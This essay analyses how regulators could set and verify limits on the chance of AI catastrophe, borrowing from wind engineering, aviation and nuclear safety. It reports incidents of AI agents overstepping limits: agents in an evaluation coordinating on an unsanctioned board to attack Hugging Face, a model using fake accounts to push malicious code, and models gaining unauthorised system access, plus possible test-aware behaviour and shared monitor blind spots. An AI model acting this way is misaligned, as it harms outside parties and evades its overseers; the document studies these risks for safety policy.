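A figure such as 1 in 10,000 can look like a measurement when it is largely guesswork. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty, especially when people use them to compare very different dangers. Participants in the OECD talks worried that numbers also hide value judgements. A stated risk can also differ from the actual failure rate. The MIRI article puts the rate for crewed launches at close to 1%, well above NASA's limit.

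This criticism applies to the estimate much more than to the limit. A limit is a decision about how much risk to accept, so it can be exact even if the risk is measured poorly. A crude estimate can still be informative. The MIRI article takes 5% to 10% as the median expert estimate of extinction from AI, based on a 2023 survey. Suppose the true figure is 10%, spread evenly over 50 years. That is about 0.2% a year, some 200,000 times Russell's limit. Even if the experts' figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 200 times the limit.

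A stated limit makes the problem worse in one respect, because it gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. On average, the survey's experts agreed that companies may play down risks to stay under a limit, giving the statement a score of 1.44. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates themselves, or have separate assessors each judge one step of an attack, such as obtaining a pathogen or releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily steer the overall estimate.

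Safety margins help as well. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to leave room for later improvements in a model, for tests that understate its abilities and for safeguards that users get around. This is the closest AI rules come to a load factor, but Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often leave out such a margin. Even with margins, the surveyed experts were evenly balanced on whether breaching a risk limit should automatically block a release, with an average score of 0.00.

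### A limit read as permission

If a law tolerates a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, a company at 1 in 11,000 may see no reason to improve. Building codes have this weakness, since a beam that barely passes is legal even if a slightly stronger one would cost only a few dollars more.

Many industries handle residual risk by setting two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce, while risk below the lower limit needs no further reduction. In between, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means adding safeguards until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The idea comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Critics call ALARP vague and say it can stifle innovation, but the experts in the survey favored using it for AI (0.90).

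The size of an AI catastrophe also makes this principle hard to apply. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. It saves an expected 0.05 lives a year. If the regulator values a life at $10 million, the benefit is $500,000 a year, which the company can sensibly compare with the safeguard's cost. If the attack would instead cause human extinction, the same safeguard saves an expected 40,000 lives a year, worth $400 billion. Almost no safeguard would be disproportionately expensive, so a company could no longer use "reasonably practicable" to decide when to stop adding them. The regulator would have to rely mainly on a hard upper limit on risk.

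Who sets the threshold also matters. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that, because society has never agreed on a tolerance for AI risk, developers can adopt the vocabulary of safety engineering while setting thresholds that nobody can verify. A company could do the same with a residual risk figure it chose for itself. In American aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures and manufacturers have to meet it.

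### Measuring against a moving baseline

Many developers avoid stating a total risk by asking how much risk their model adds, which is called its marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the right quantity to limit for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, as long as the company states the increase in absolute terms. A percentage can mislead because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

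The choice of baseline is a problem. Ziosi and colleagues found developers measuring against human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. If each new model adds only 10% to the risk left by the one before, every release looks minor, but after 20 releases the risk is almost seven times as high. The 2025 clauses that let Anthropic and OpenAI relax their safeguards to match a competitor's carried the same danger.

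Under a related principle, European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. This keeps risk from rising only if the existing system serves as a fixed baseline. America's load committee also began from existing practice, but its published targets let later committees compare each new edition with fixed numbers as well as with the previous edition.

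## Per query, per model or per year: over what window should AI risk be counted?

Every limit on risk has to be stated per unit of exposure. Aviation regulators use the flight-hour, and nuclear regulators use the reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit the yearly business cycle. But they point out that a group could take several years to develop a biological weapon, so an attack that a model made possible might come after the 12 months had ended.

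### One limit in six units

Suppose a regulator allows a developer a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and people send its models a billion queries a day, or 365 billion a year. Call the chance that any one query causes a catastrophe p. If the queries are independent, the formula that wind engineers use for a building's lifetime works here too, with queries in place of years:

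1 − (1 − p)^(365 billion) = 1/10,000

For numbers this small, p is almost exactly 1/10,000 divided by 365 billion. This is about 3 × 10^−16, or one catastrophe in roughly 3.65 quadrillion queries.

A per-query limit that sounds strict can be far too loose. At a billion queries a day, applying aviation's figure of one in a billion to each query would allow an average of one catastrophe a day.

The table converts the same limit into six units. It assumes independent failures, 100 queries per task, ten model releases a year, ten developers of equal size and 20 years of use.

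| Exposure unit | Equivalent limit | What the unit hides |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 3 in 10^16 | How many queries people send, and whether failures come together |
| Task | 3 in 10^14 | How long the system works, and how freely |
| Model release | 1 in 100,000 | How widely and how long people use the model, and what happened before release |
| Developer, per year | 1 in 10,000 | How many developers there are |
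| Industry, per year | 1 in 1,000 | Which developer causes the risk, and how many years it lasts |
| Whole period of use | 2% | When the risk is highest |

Some queries are much more dangerous than others. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even an innocent rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can give no dangerous answers in a small trial but still give some once people send it billions of requests. A harmful answer is also far less serious than a catastrophe, so someone would still have to estimate how often harmful answers lead to catastrophes.

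Tasks vary just as much. According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agents can now complete some tasks that would take people weeks. A per-task limit would allow the same risk for weeks' worth of unsupervised work as for fixing a spreadsheet.

Counting risk per model makes most sense for the danger of training a new one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing labs, separates the danger of having a capable model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which builds up with each gain in ability. A limit per month or year suits the danger from use but fits training less well, because one developer might make a single small advance in a year and another five large ones. Wind engineers don't have this problem, because putting up a new building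 doesn't create a new kind of wind hazard.

### When copies fail together

An average risk of 3 × 10^−16 per query would keep a developer within its yearly limit even if failures were linked, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the number of queries multiplied by the average chance per query. But the average doesn't show that linked failures follow a very different pattern from unlinked ones.

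Suppose a model fails seriously once in a trillion queries on average. If the failures are independent, the developer has a 31% chance of seeing at least one in a year, and when it does, it will usually see only one. Now suppose failures come only in groups of 1,000, because some event sets off the same flaw in 1,000 copies at once. The average is still one in a trillion, but the chance of any failure in a year falls to about 1 in 2,700. Grouped failures may be safer where a single bad answer is enough to cause harm, but they are much more dangerous where an attack needs hundreds of agents working together. They are also harder to detect in advance, because the developer would probably see no failures for centuries.

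A larger fleet of agents doesn't average this risk away. If each agent's losses have a standard deviation of σ, and the losses of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average loss across n agents has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If losses are uncorrelated across 10,000 agents, the standard deviation of the average loss per agent is 1% of σ, the standard deviation for a single agent. With a correlation of only 0.1, it stays above about 32% of σ however many agents there are. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, prove a similar result for the worst losses when a fleet of agents shares one underlying model. Their numbers are illustrative, so they don't establish how large the shared risk is in practice. But the result does mean that a regulator who limits each agent's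 work also needs a separate limit for the whole fleet.

Shared flaws also weaken safeguards. Suppose three AI monitors check every action, and each misses 1 dangerous action in 1,000. If their misses are independent, all three will miss 1 dangerous action in a billion. If a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, they will all miss about 1 in 10,000.

Using different programs or suppliers prevents fewer shared failures than one might hope. Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a replication with 48 versions written by 23 AI models, which also shared many failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different companies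 choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. The problem may grow as models improve. In the financial-market experiments of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. None of these studies measured catastrophic failures, which could be more or less closely linked than wrong answers are.

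### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents together attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how quickly it grew:

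| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI starts experiments that launch tens of thousands of agents, meant to be isolated from one another. In the evening, one posts the first message on an unsanctioned message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 have joined. |
| 11 July | By the afternoon, about 700 agents are taking part in the attack. |
| 12–13 July | Many agents' runs end, and activity on the board drops. |

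In all, about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

If there were 20,000 agents in total, the 700 attackers made up 3.5% of them. The agents did not decide independently. They found one another, shared information and divided up the work, so a similar batch might produce no attackers or thousands. If each agent had instead had an independent 3.5% chance of attacking, almost every batch of that size would produce about 650 to 750 attackers. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one account of the investigation, stresses that these were separate agents and not part of a test designed for teams.

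The shared model was probably only part of the cause. In a separate summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the attack to one internal model and roughly 5% of the activity to another, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were also in contact, and many had unintentionally been given the same kind of impossible task. The evidence doesn't show how many would have attacked without the message board.

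The number of failures depends on the exposure unit. Counting by agent run gives 700 failures, counting by evaluation gives one, and counting by customer query gives none, because no customer was involved.

### Short bursts and slow harm

The averaging time in a wind code determines which peaks are averaged out, and averaging can hide bursts of AI misuse in the same way. If a developer usually detects 100 serious attempts a day but detects 3,000 on one day, that day's count is 30 times the usual rate, while the daily average for a 30-day month only about doubles, to 197.

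Engineers can estimate the strongest gust from an hourly mean because they have measured the usual ratio between the two. Nobody has an equivalent ratio for AI misuse, so we can infer very little about the worst day from a rule that limits only the monthly rate.

A window can also be too short. Under a "single incident" rule like California's, a long series of small frauds or attacks might never count as a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes counting harm either per event or over a period of time, which would cover both a sudden disaster and a slow one.

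A one-year counting period should not restart every January. If an attack kills 30 people in December and 30 more in January, neither calendar year exceeds California's threshold of 50 deaths, but a 12-month window that moves forward each day would include all 60. Wind records have the same problem when the worst ten minutes of a storm are split between two readings.

### How often to look

Periodic tests are better at catching a model's abilities than short bursts of behavior, just as hourly wind readings are better at catching long storms than brief ones. An ability usually persists from one test to the next, so a quarterly evaluation will probably find it, though perhaps late. The events at OpenAI took about five days from the first message to the drop in activity, so a one-day check every 90 days would have had roughly a 1-in-18 chance of falling on one of those days.

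Reports triggered by a change can fill some of the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that developers report on their automation of AI research every quarter and whenever something material changes. The change-triggered reports would help with a sudden jump in ability, if the developer noticed it.

*CENTRY* (2026) goes further and proposes tracking risk continuously. An organization would set a total risk budget, divide it among its datasets, hardware and models, and keep updating its estimate of how much each was using. But it is hard to know what data to base those estimates on. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was not aware that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Even afterwards, Wijk and colleagues had so many long transcripts that they left much of the analysis to AI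 agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Some harm may also happen too fast for monitoring to help. Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of monitoring changes the chance of an irreversible disaster, but they assume that nobody can intercept the action once it begins. Where people or software can step in, frequent checks are still valuable.

### A short service life in a growing industry

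A building stands for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months. If a regulator set a risk limit for each model's lifetime, the count would restart with every release, and a developer could take on more total risk by releasing more models.

A yearly limit avoids this, but it becomes harder to meet as use grows. If the number of queries doubles every year, a developer that starts at the limit has to halve the chance of catastrophe per query every year to stay within it. By the tenth year, each query must be 512 times less likely to cause a catastrophe than in the first. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the risk per query never falls, the yearly risk reaches about 5% in the tenth year. The total risk over ten years is then about 10%, compared with 0.1% if the developer had kept to the limit. More capable models could raise the risk faster still.

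A limit on the ten years as a whole has the opposite weakness, because it allows the annual risk to climb. If the limit is 1% and the risk doubles every year, the developer can begin at about 1 in 100,000 a year and finish at about 1 in 200. Lifetime limits for buildings on a warming coast have the same weakness.

With AI, nobody knows when the period of risk will end. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, therefore measures risk between two milestones: AI that fully automates coding, and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. In its example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover between the two is 75% at full speed, and regulation reduces it to about 40%. With three companies, that works out to an average limit of roughly 1% a month for each.

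If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, their combined risk reaches 40% after about 17 months and 66% after three years. A monthly limit therefore controls the total risk only if someone also limits the number of months or tightens the monthly limit over time.

The danger may also vary greatly from month to month. AI Futures Project expects the early months to be safer and would therefore set the maximum for a single month above 1%. Gan's scenario uses the same 75% figure over an 18-month period and assumes that most of the danger comes near the end. The chance of catastrophe is 29% in the first 15 months and, if the world gets through those, 65% in the last three. These are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts, but under them a limit on the average monthly risk would be badly misleading.

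### Training and internal use

A building's frame can fail during construction, and an AI model can cause harm before its release or without ever being released. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that primarily drove the break-in was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a risk limit counted per release would not have covered it.

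Even a window that includes internal use can be too narrow. The independent investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, but Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of the company's own systems continued after 13 July.

Current rules cover this stage unevenly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the European duty to report incidents has important limitations, and that regulators will need to interpret it in light of the law's purpose to keep similar events from going unreported. Company frameworks can also have gaps. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind set no criteria for how much risk to accept from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) because it considered its thresholds for that danger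 exploratory.

A yearly limit per developer could cover all of this if it included every copy the developer runs, from the start of training until the last copy is shut down.

### One developer or the whole industry?

The case for a limit on each developer is mainly practical. A developer controls its own training, safeguards and releases, so a regulator knows whom to inspect and whom to penalize. There are also few developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts the number of American firms making frontier systems at five to ten.

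People care about the chance that any AI firm causes a catastrophe, and if each firm has its own limit, every new firm adds to that chance. A firm could also double its allowance by splitting in two. A limit on the whole industry prevents this.

Competition strengthens the case for an industry-wide rule. In Gan's model, a lab gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates, because a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' businesses too. In the baseline scenario, three racing labs have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule made all three move at the pace best for them jointly, the period would stretch from 18 to 69 months and the chance would fall to about 6%. If only one lab slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, so a company would hesitate to slow down alone. The percentages depend heavily on the scenario's assumptions.

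A regulator that sets an industry-wide limit must then divide it among firms. Suppose the total is 1 in 10,000 a year. Ten equal shares would give each firm 1 in 100,000, but a small laboratory would get as much as the largest company, and the regulator would have to reduce everyone's share whenever a new firm arrived. Shares based on computing power or revenue would reward the biggest firms for growing. The regulator could instead let firms trade their shares, so that those able to improve safety most cheaply would do so first and sell the part of their share they no longer needed. This would work only if the risk estimates were reliable, because a firm that underestimated its own risk would appear to have part of its share left to sell.

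An American regulator cannot assign shares to Chinese companies, even though their models could harm Americans. AI Futures Project suggests setting the American limit at a level the United States could achieve alone, then tightening it if China adopts similar rules or relaxing it if China accelerates.

An industry-wide yearly limit divided into developer shares seems better than a figure chosen separately for each firm. If the shares add up to the limit, the chance that at least one firm causes a catastrophe stays within it, even when the firms' failures are linked. However, some disasters might have no single cause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, treats interactions between different companies' agents, such as those of two banks, as a separate source of risk. A regulator would have to reserve part of the limit for such interactions, because they could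 be dangerous even if each developer stayed within its share.

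## Can the chance of a rare AI failure be estimated as rare winds are?

A limit on the yearly chance of AI catastrophe is useful only if someone can tell whether a developer is within it. Wind engineers face a similar problem, because most weather stations have only a few decades of gust records and the American standard uses wind speeds with return periods of up to 3,000 years. They estimate these rarer winds with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a set of measurements. AI researchers have recently applied the same theory to language models.

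### From decades of records to a 700-year wind

The average of many independent measurements tends to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual measurements are distributed. Extreme value theory gives a similar result for the largest of many measurements, which tends to follow one of three families of curve. An engineer can therefore study the worst winds without first modelling all the ordinary ones.

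The classical method keeps only the strongest gust of each year. Wind engineers usually assume that these yearly maxima follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that a year brings no gust above a speed y is

exp(−exp(−(y − ω)/ψ))

Here ω is the most common yearly maximum, and ψ measures how much the maxima vary. For long return periods, the speed with a return period of T years is then very close to

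V_T = ω + ψ ln T

In Peterka and Shahid's relation, which links the old load factor of 1.6 to a 700-year wind, each tenfold increase in the return period T adds the same number of miles per hour to the wind speed.

Keeping one gust a year wastes data, because the second-worst storm of a violent year may be stronger than the worst storm of a calm one. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every gust above some high speed b. In theory, these gusts follow the generalized Pareto distribution, so a gust that exceeds b has this chance of also exceeding y:

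(1 + ξ(y − b)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how far gusts typically go beyond the threshold. The shape parameter ξ controls how quickly the chance of exceeding a given speed shrinks at very high speeds. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−(y − b)/σ), which corresponds to the Gumbel distribution. When ξ is negative, there is a maximum possible wind speed. When ξ is positive, the chance shrinks more slowly than when ξ is zero, so extreme winds are more likely.

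In *Maps of Non-hurricane Non-tornadic Wind Speeds With Specified Mean Recurrence Intervals*, Pintar, Simiu and colleagues (2015) used a form of the second method to produce the wind speeds used in today's American maps outside hurricane regions, starting with 1,180 weather stations. One storm can cause several high readings, so they grouped thunderstorm gusts less than six hours apart, and other gusts less than four days apart, and kept only the strongest in each group. Ordinary winds distort the curve if the threshold is too low, and too few peaks remain if it is too high, so they tried many thresholds at each station, each leaving between 4 and 15 peaks a year for each type of storm, and chose the ones that fitted the theory best.

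Pintar and colleagues dropped stations with less than 15 years of data or with other problems, such as nearby buildings, leaving 575. Finally, they smoothed the results across the country, so that the value at each point on the map depends on roughly the nearest fifth of the stations, with the closest counting most.

Thunderstorms and larger storms get separate curves because they behave differently. Hintermaier and Lin cite earlier work showing that mixing the types makes extreme winds look weaker than they are. The yearly chances from the two curves can then be added. If a 110 mph gust has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 from thunderstorms and 1 in 4,000 from other storms, its total chance is about 1 in 800.

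Hurricanes are too rare for local records to be much use, so the American maps rely on simulated storms for hurricane winds. A program draws each storm's starting point, date, direction, speed and central pressure from the historical record. It then moves the storm step by step, using statistical rules that account for conditions such as sea temperature, and calculates the wind at each site from the storm's pressure and size. If the program simulates 30,000 years, the 3,000-year hurricane wind at a site is roughly the speed that hurricanes exceed there in ten of those years. Simulating more years reduces random error but can't correct a mistake in the rules, which come from a much shorter record of real storms.

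The old single map needed different multipliers for important buildings in hurricane regions, where wind speeds increase faster with return period. Vickery, Wadhera and colleagues (2009) explain in *Ultimate Wind Load Design Gust Wind Speeds in the United States* that the separate maps introduced in 2010 made these multipliers unnecessary.

### How much depends on the shape of the tail

Pintar and colleagues fixed ξ at 0, −0.05 or −0.1 rather than estimating it from each station's data, and fitted the rest of the curve. The American standard uses 0.

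The table shows how much this choice matters at an invented site where the 10-year wind is 76 mph and the 50-year wind is 90 mph. It extends each curve with the general formula V_T = ω + ψ(T^ξ − 1)/ξ, which becomes the Gumbel formula as ξ approaches zero. The positive value is included for comparison.

| Shape ξ | 700-year wind (mph) | 3,000-year wind (mph) | 100,000-year wind (mph) | Maximum possible (mph) |
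|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 118 | 138 | 197 | None |
| 0 (Gumbel) | 113 | 126 | 156 | None |
| −0.05 | 111 | 121 | 143 | 257 |
| −0.1 | 109 | 117 | 133 | 170 |

Fifty years of records would hardly be enough to distinguish these curves, yet at 3,000 years they span 21 mph. If the true shape parameter is 0 and a committee assumes −0.1, the 117 mph wind it calls a 3,000-year wind would be about a 1,100-year wind. A building designed for it would still have about 87% of the intended strength.

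Estimating the shape, ξ, separately for each station can give badly wrong results. At a station between Atlanta and Birmingham, one non-thunderstorm gust reached nearly 100 mph, while the others ranged from about 30 to 70 mph. Pintar and colleagues fitted ξ to these winds and got 0.31. With that shape, the 3,000-year wind at the site in the table would be about 180 mph.

Engineers have several reasons to trust the Gumbel assumption anyway. When Pintar and colleagues estimated the shape at every station, it was negative for 84% of the thunderstorm curves and 76% of the others, so the Gumbel value of zero probably errs towards stronger winds. The 575 stations provide at least 8,600 station-years of data, though one storm can hit many stations, so these years aren't fully independent. For hurricanes, known physical links between a storm's pressure, size and wind speed limit what the simulation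 can produce. Even in a warming climate, wind changes slowly enough that decades-old records remain informative.

### The same mathematics applied to language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a question 9,999 times and give a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues treat the chance that a query gets a harmful answer much as engineers treat wind speed. The chance is negligible for most queries but far higher for a few, and those few can account for most of the risk. They wanted to test only a few hundred queries and forecast the highest chance of a harmful answer among tens of thousands.

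They convert each query's probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), and use only the ten highest scores in the test. If the tail has the Gumbel shape, these points should lie close to a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

Extending the line gives the score that only 1 query in 90,000 should exceed.

Suppose that 1 test query in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance of getting a harmful answer, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On this line it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 at 1 query in 10,000 and 1.78 at 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst of the 1,000 test queries.

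To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated how likely four models were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. From samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores, was off by 2.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 250.

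The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The simpler method probably does worse because ordinary queries dominate its curve, much as ordinary breezes would distort a wind engineer's curve.

The method also worked in a test without hostile users. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions like those a business might give a model, and used multiple-choice questions to test whether any led the model to choose actions such as seeking power. The worst-case forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

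These are good results for such a new technique, but they are much rougher than wind estimates. The standard error of the 700-year wind outside hurricane regions is less than a tenth of the speed. The extrapolation is also short. Going from 1,000 queries to 90,000 means extrapolating by a factor of 90, about the same as estimating a 3,000-year wind from a 33-year weather record. A popular service might receive a billion queries in a day, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, the same as estimating a 33-million-year wind from that 33-year record.

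### Finding rare answers with fewer samples

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance of one fixed harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in other words. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the chance of any harmful answer, using another AI model to judge which answers were harmful. They asked five small models 313 harmful questions, with no tricks to get around the safety training. They first took each model's most likely answer, then drew 10,000 random answers to every question.

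| Model | Questions with a harmful answer on the first try | After 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two of the models look equally safe after one answer, but not after 10,000. A developer could hardly take 10,000 samples for every question, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered version, and weighted each harmful answer to correct for the change. The weight is p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. The estimated chance of a harmful answer is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples.

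For example, suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of those answers is 10,000 times less likely to come from the original. In 1,000 samples, about 100 answers are harmful. Each counts as 1/10,000 of an answer, so the original's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer is 1 in 100,000. Sampling the original 1,000 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

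The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

Rewording a question can change the risk greatly. For one question to Phi-4, it changed the risk from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues so also estimated the risk of a whole collection of questions. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst case among the rest, and the predictions were close.

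Importance sampling requires access to a model's inner workings, so outside testers often can't use it. The AI judge can also make mistakes. The experiments covered single answers, not agents that work for hours, although Angell and colleagues describe how the method could be extended to longer exchanges.

### From a bad answer to a catastrophe

A harmful answer is more like a strong gust than a collapsed building. Engineers use wind-tunnel measurements and laboratory tests of steel to estimate whether a gust will make a building collapse, but AI researchers have few comparable measurements of the steps between a harmful answer and a catastrophe.

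Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, stress that a dangerous ability is a source of risk, not a risk in itself. For harm to occur, someone has to want to do it, get the model's help, carry out the remaining steps and overcome the target's defences. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success. But a model that helps with one step will probably help with the others. If a single underlying skill decides them all, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10, with the same estimate for each step. Five steps have 10 pairs that could be linked, and ten steps have 45. Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models assume there are no such links.

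Unlike wind, attackers also adapt to find weak points. If a query has a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who repeats it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Attackers can learn from refusals and share what works. Jones and colleagues left this adaptation out of their forecasts, which assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries.

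The chance of failure is also hard to estimate because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of being tested. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but may not if it came from awareness of the test.

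The 9 failures in 43 runs also don't measure how often failures would occur for ordinary users, because the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's general-release models have.

Even when a company knows how many failures there were, the estimated rate depends on what it divides by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Three failures in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. Neither figure predicts much about other settings, because all four happened in tests from one supplier that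 had mistakenly connected the models to the real internet.

Finally, each new model can do things that earlier ones could not, so an old record may not apply to it.

### What a clean test record proves

Testing can still set an upper limit on how often a system fails. As with years in a building's life, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of failure on each. Setting this equal to 5% gives

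p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. If there is one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7 in 1,000.

This method is useful for common failures but almost useless for catastrophes. A developer using it would need 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly chance of one is below 1 in 10,000. Counting queries instead of years doesn't help, because even at a billion queries a day, the developer would need about 30,000 years to collect enough queries without a catastrophe.

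The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use, the model stays the same, and the tester notices every failure. If failures come in groups of 1,000, a million trials may provide only as much evidence as a thousand independent ones. A regulator could require such a test before approval, but the result would apply only to the conditions tested.

The same arithmetic applies to aviation. To show by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight-hours, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without that failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that such rates are outside individual human experience. Aircraft makers achieve them through disciplined design and a detailed understanding of how each part works. According to the paper, modern aircraft accidents have come from incomplete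 safety requirements, and none from a failure to check that a system met its requirements. In the Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the designers had not properly dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

Developers don't understand large AI models in this way, so they have to test them mainly from the outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby say gives "very low confidence". One remedy is to surround the model with simpler parts that engineers do understand, such as a guard that checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. Another is to make the disaster impossible by design. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material, and that argument is much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely.

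Bloomfield and Rushby also separate how safe a system is from how confident the assessor is. For rare disasters, confidence can matter more. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a system's yearly risk is 1 in a million, but thinks it would be 1 in 1,000 if the analysis is wrong. The overall risk is then about 1 in 20,000, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

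### What risk models and experts add

When nobody can run enough tests, analysts can break a disaster into smaller events and estimate the chance of each. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 did this for American nuclear plants, combining the chances of component failures and human errors to estimate the chance of a serious accident.

Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, compare two ways to make such estimates for AI. The first starts with a specific scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a company. Analysts estimate how often such attacks occur, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would result. Experts then judge how much a model's test scores should change each number, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations to produce a range for the yearly damage. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the chance of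 each event depends on the events before it. A network can represent links between steps that the first method often ignores, but it requires many more estimates. The standard form also can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

These models are most useful for comparisons. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, and a developer could act on that. They are much less suited to proving that a company is within a safety limit, which requires an upper bound on the total risk. Each model covers only some of the ways a disaster could happen, so many may give only a lower bound.

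Models of AI catastrophes are also hard to check because the events they describe have never happened, whereas insurers can compare a flood model with flood records. Analysts can vary the inputs to see whether the conclusion changes, or compare several models built on different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. These checks can expose a fragile estimate, but models that agree can still all be wrong.

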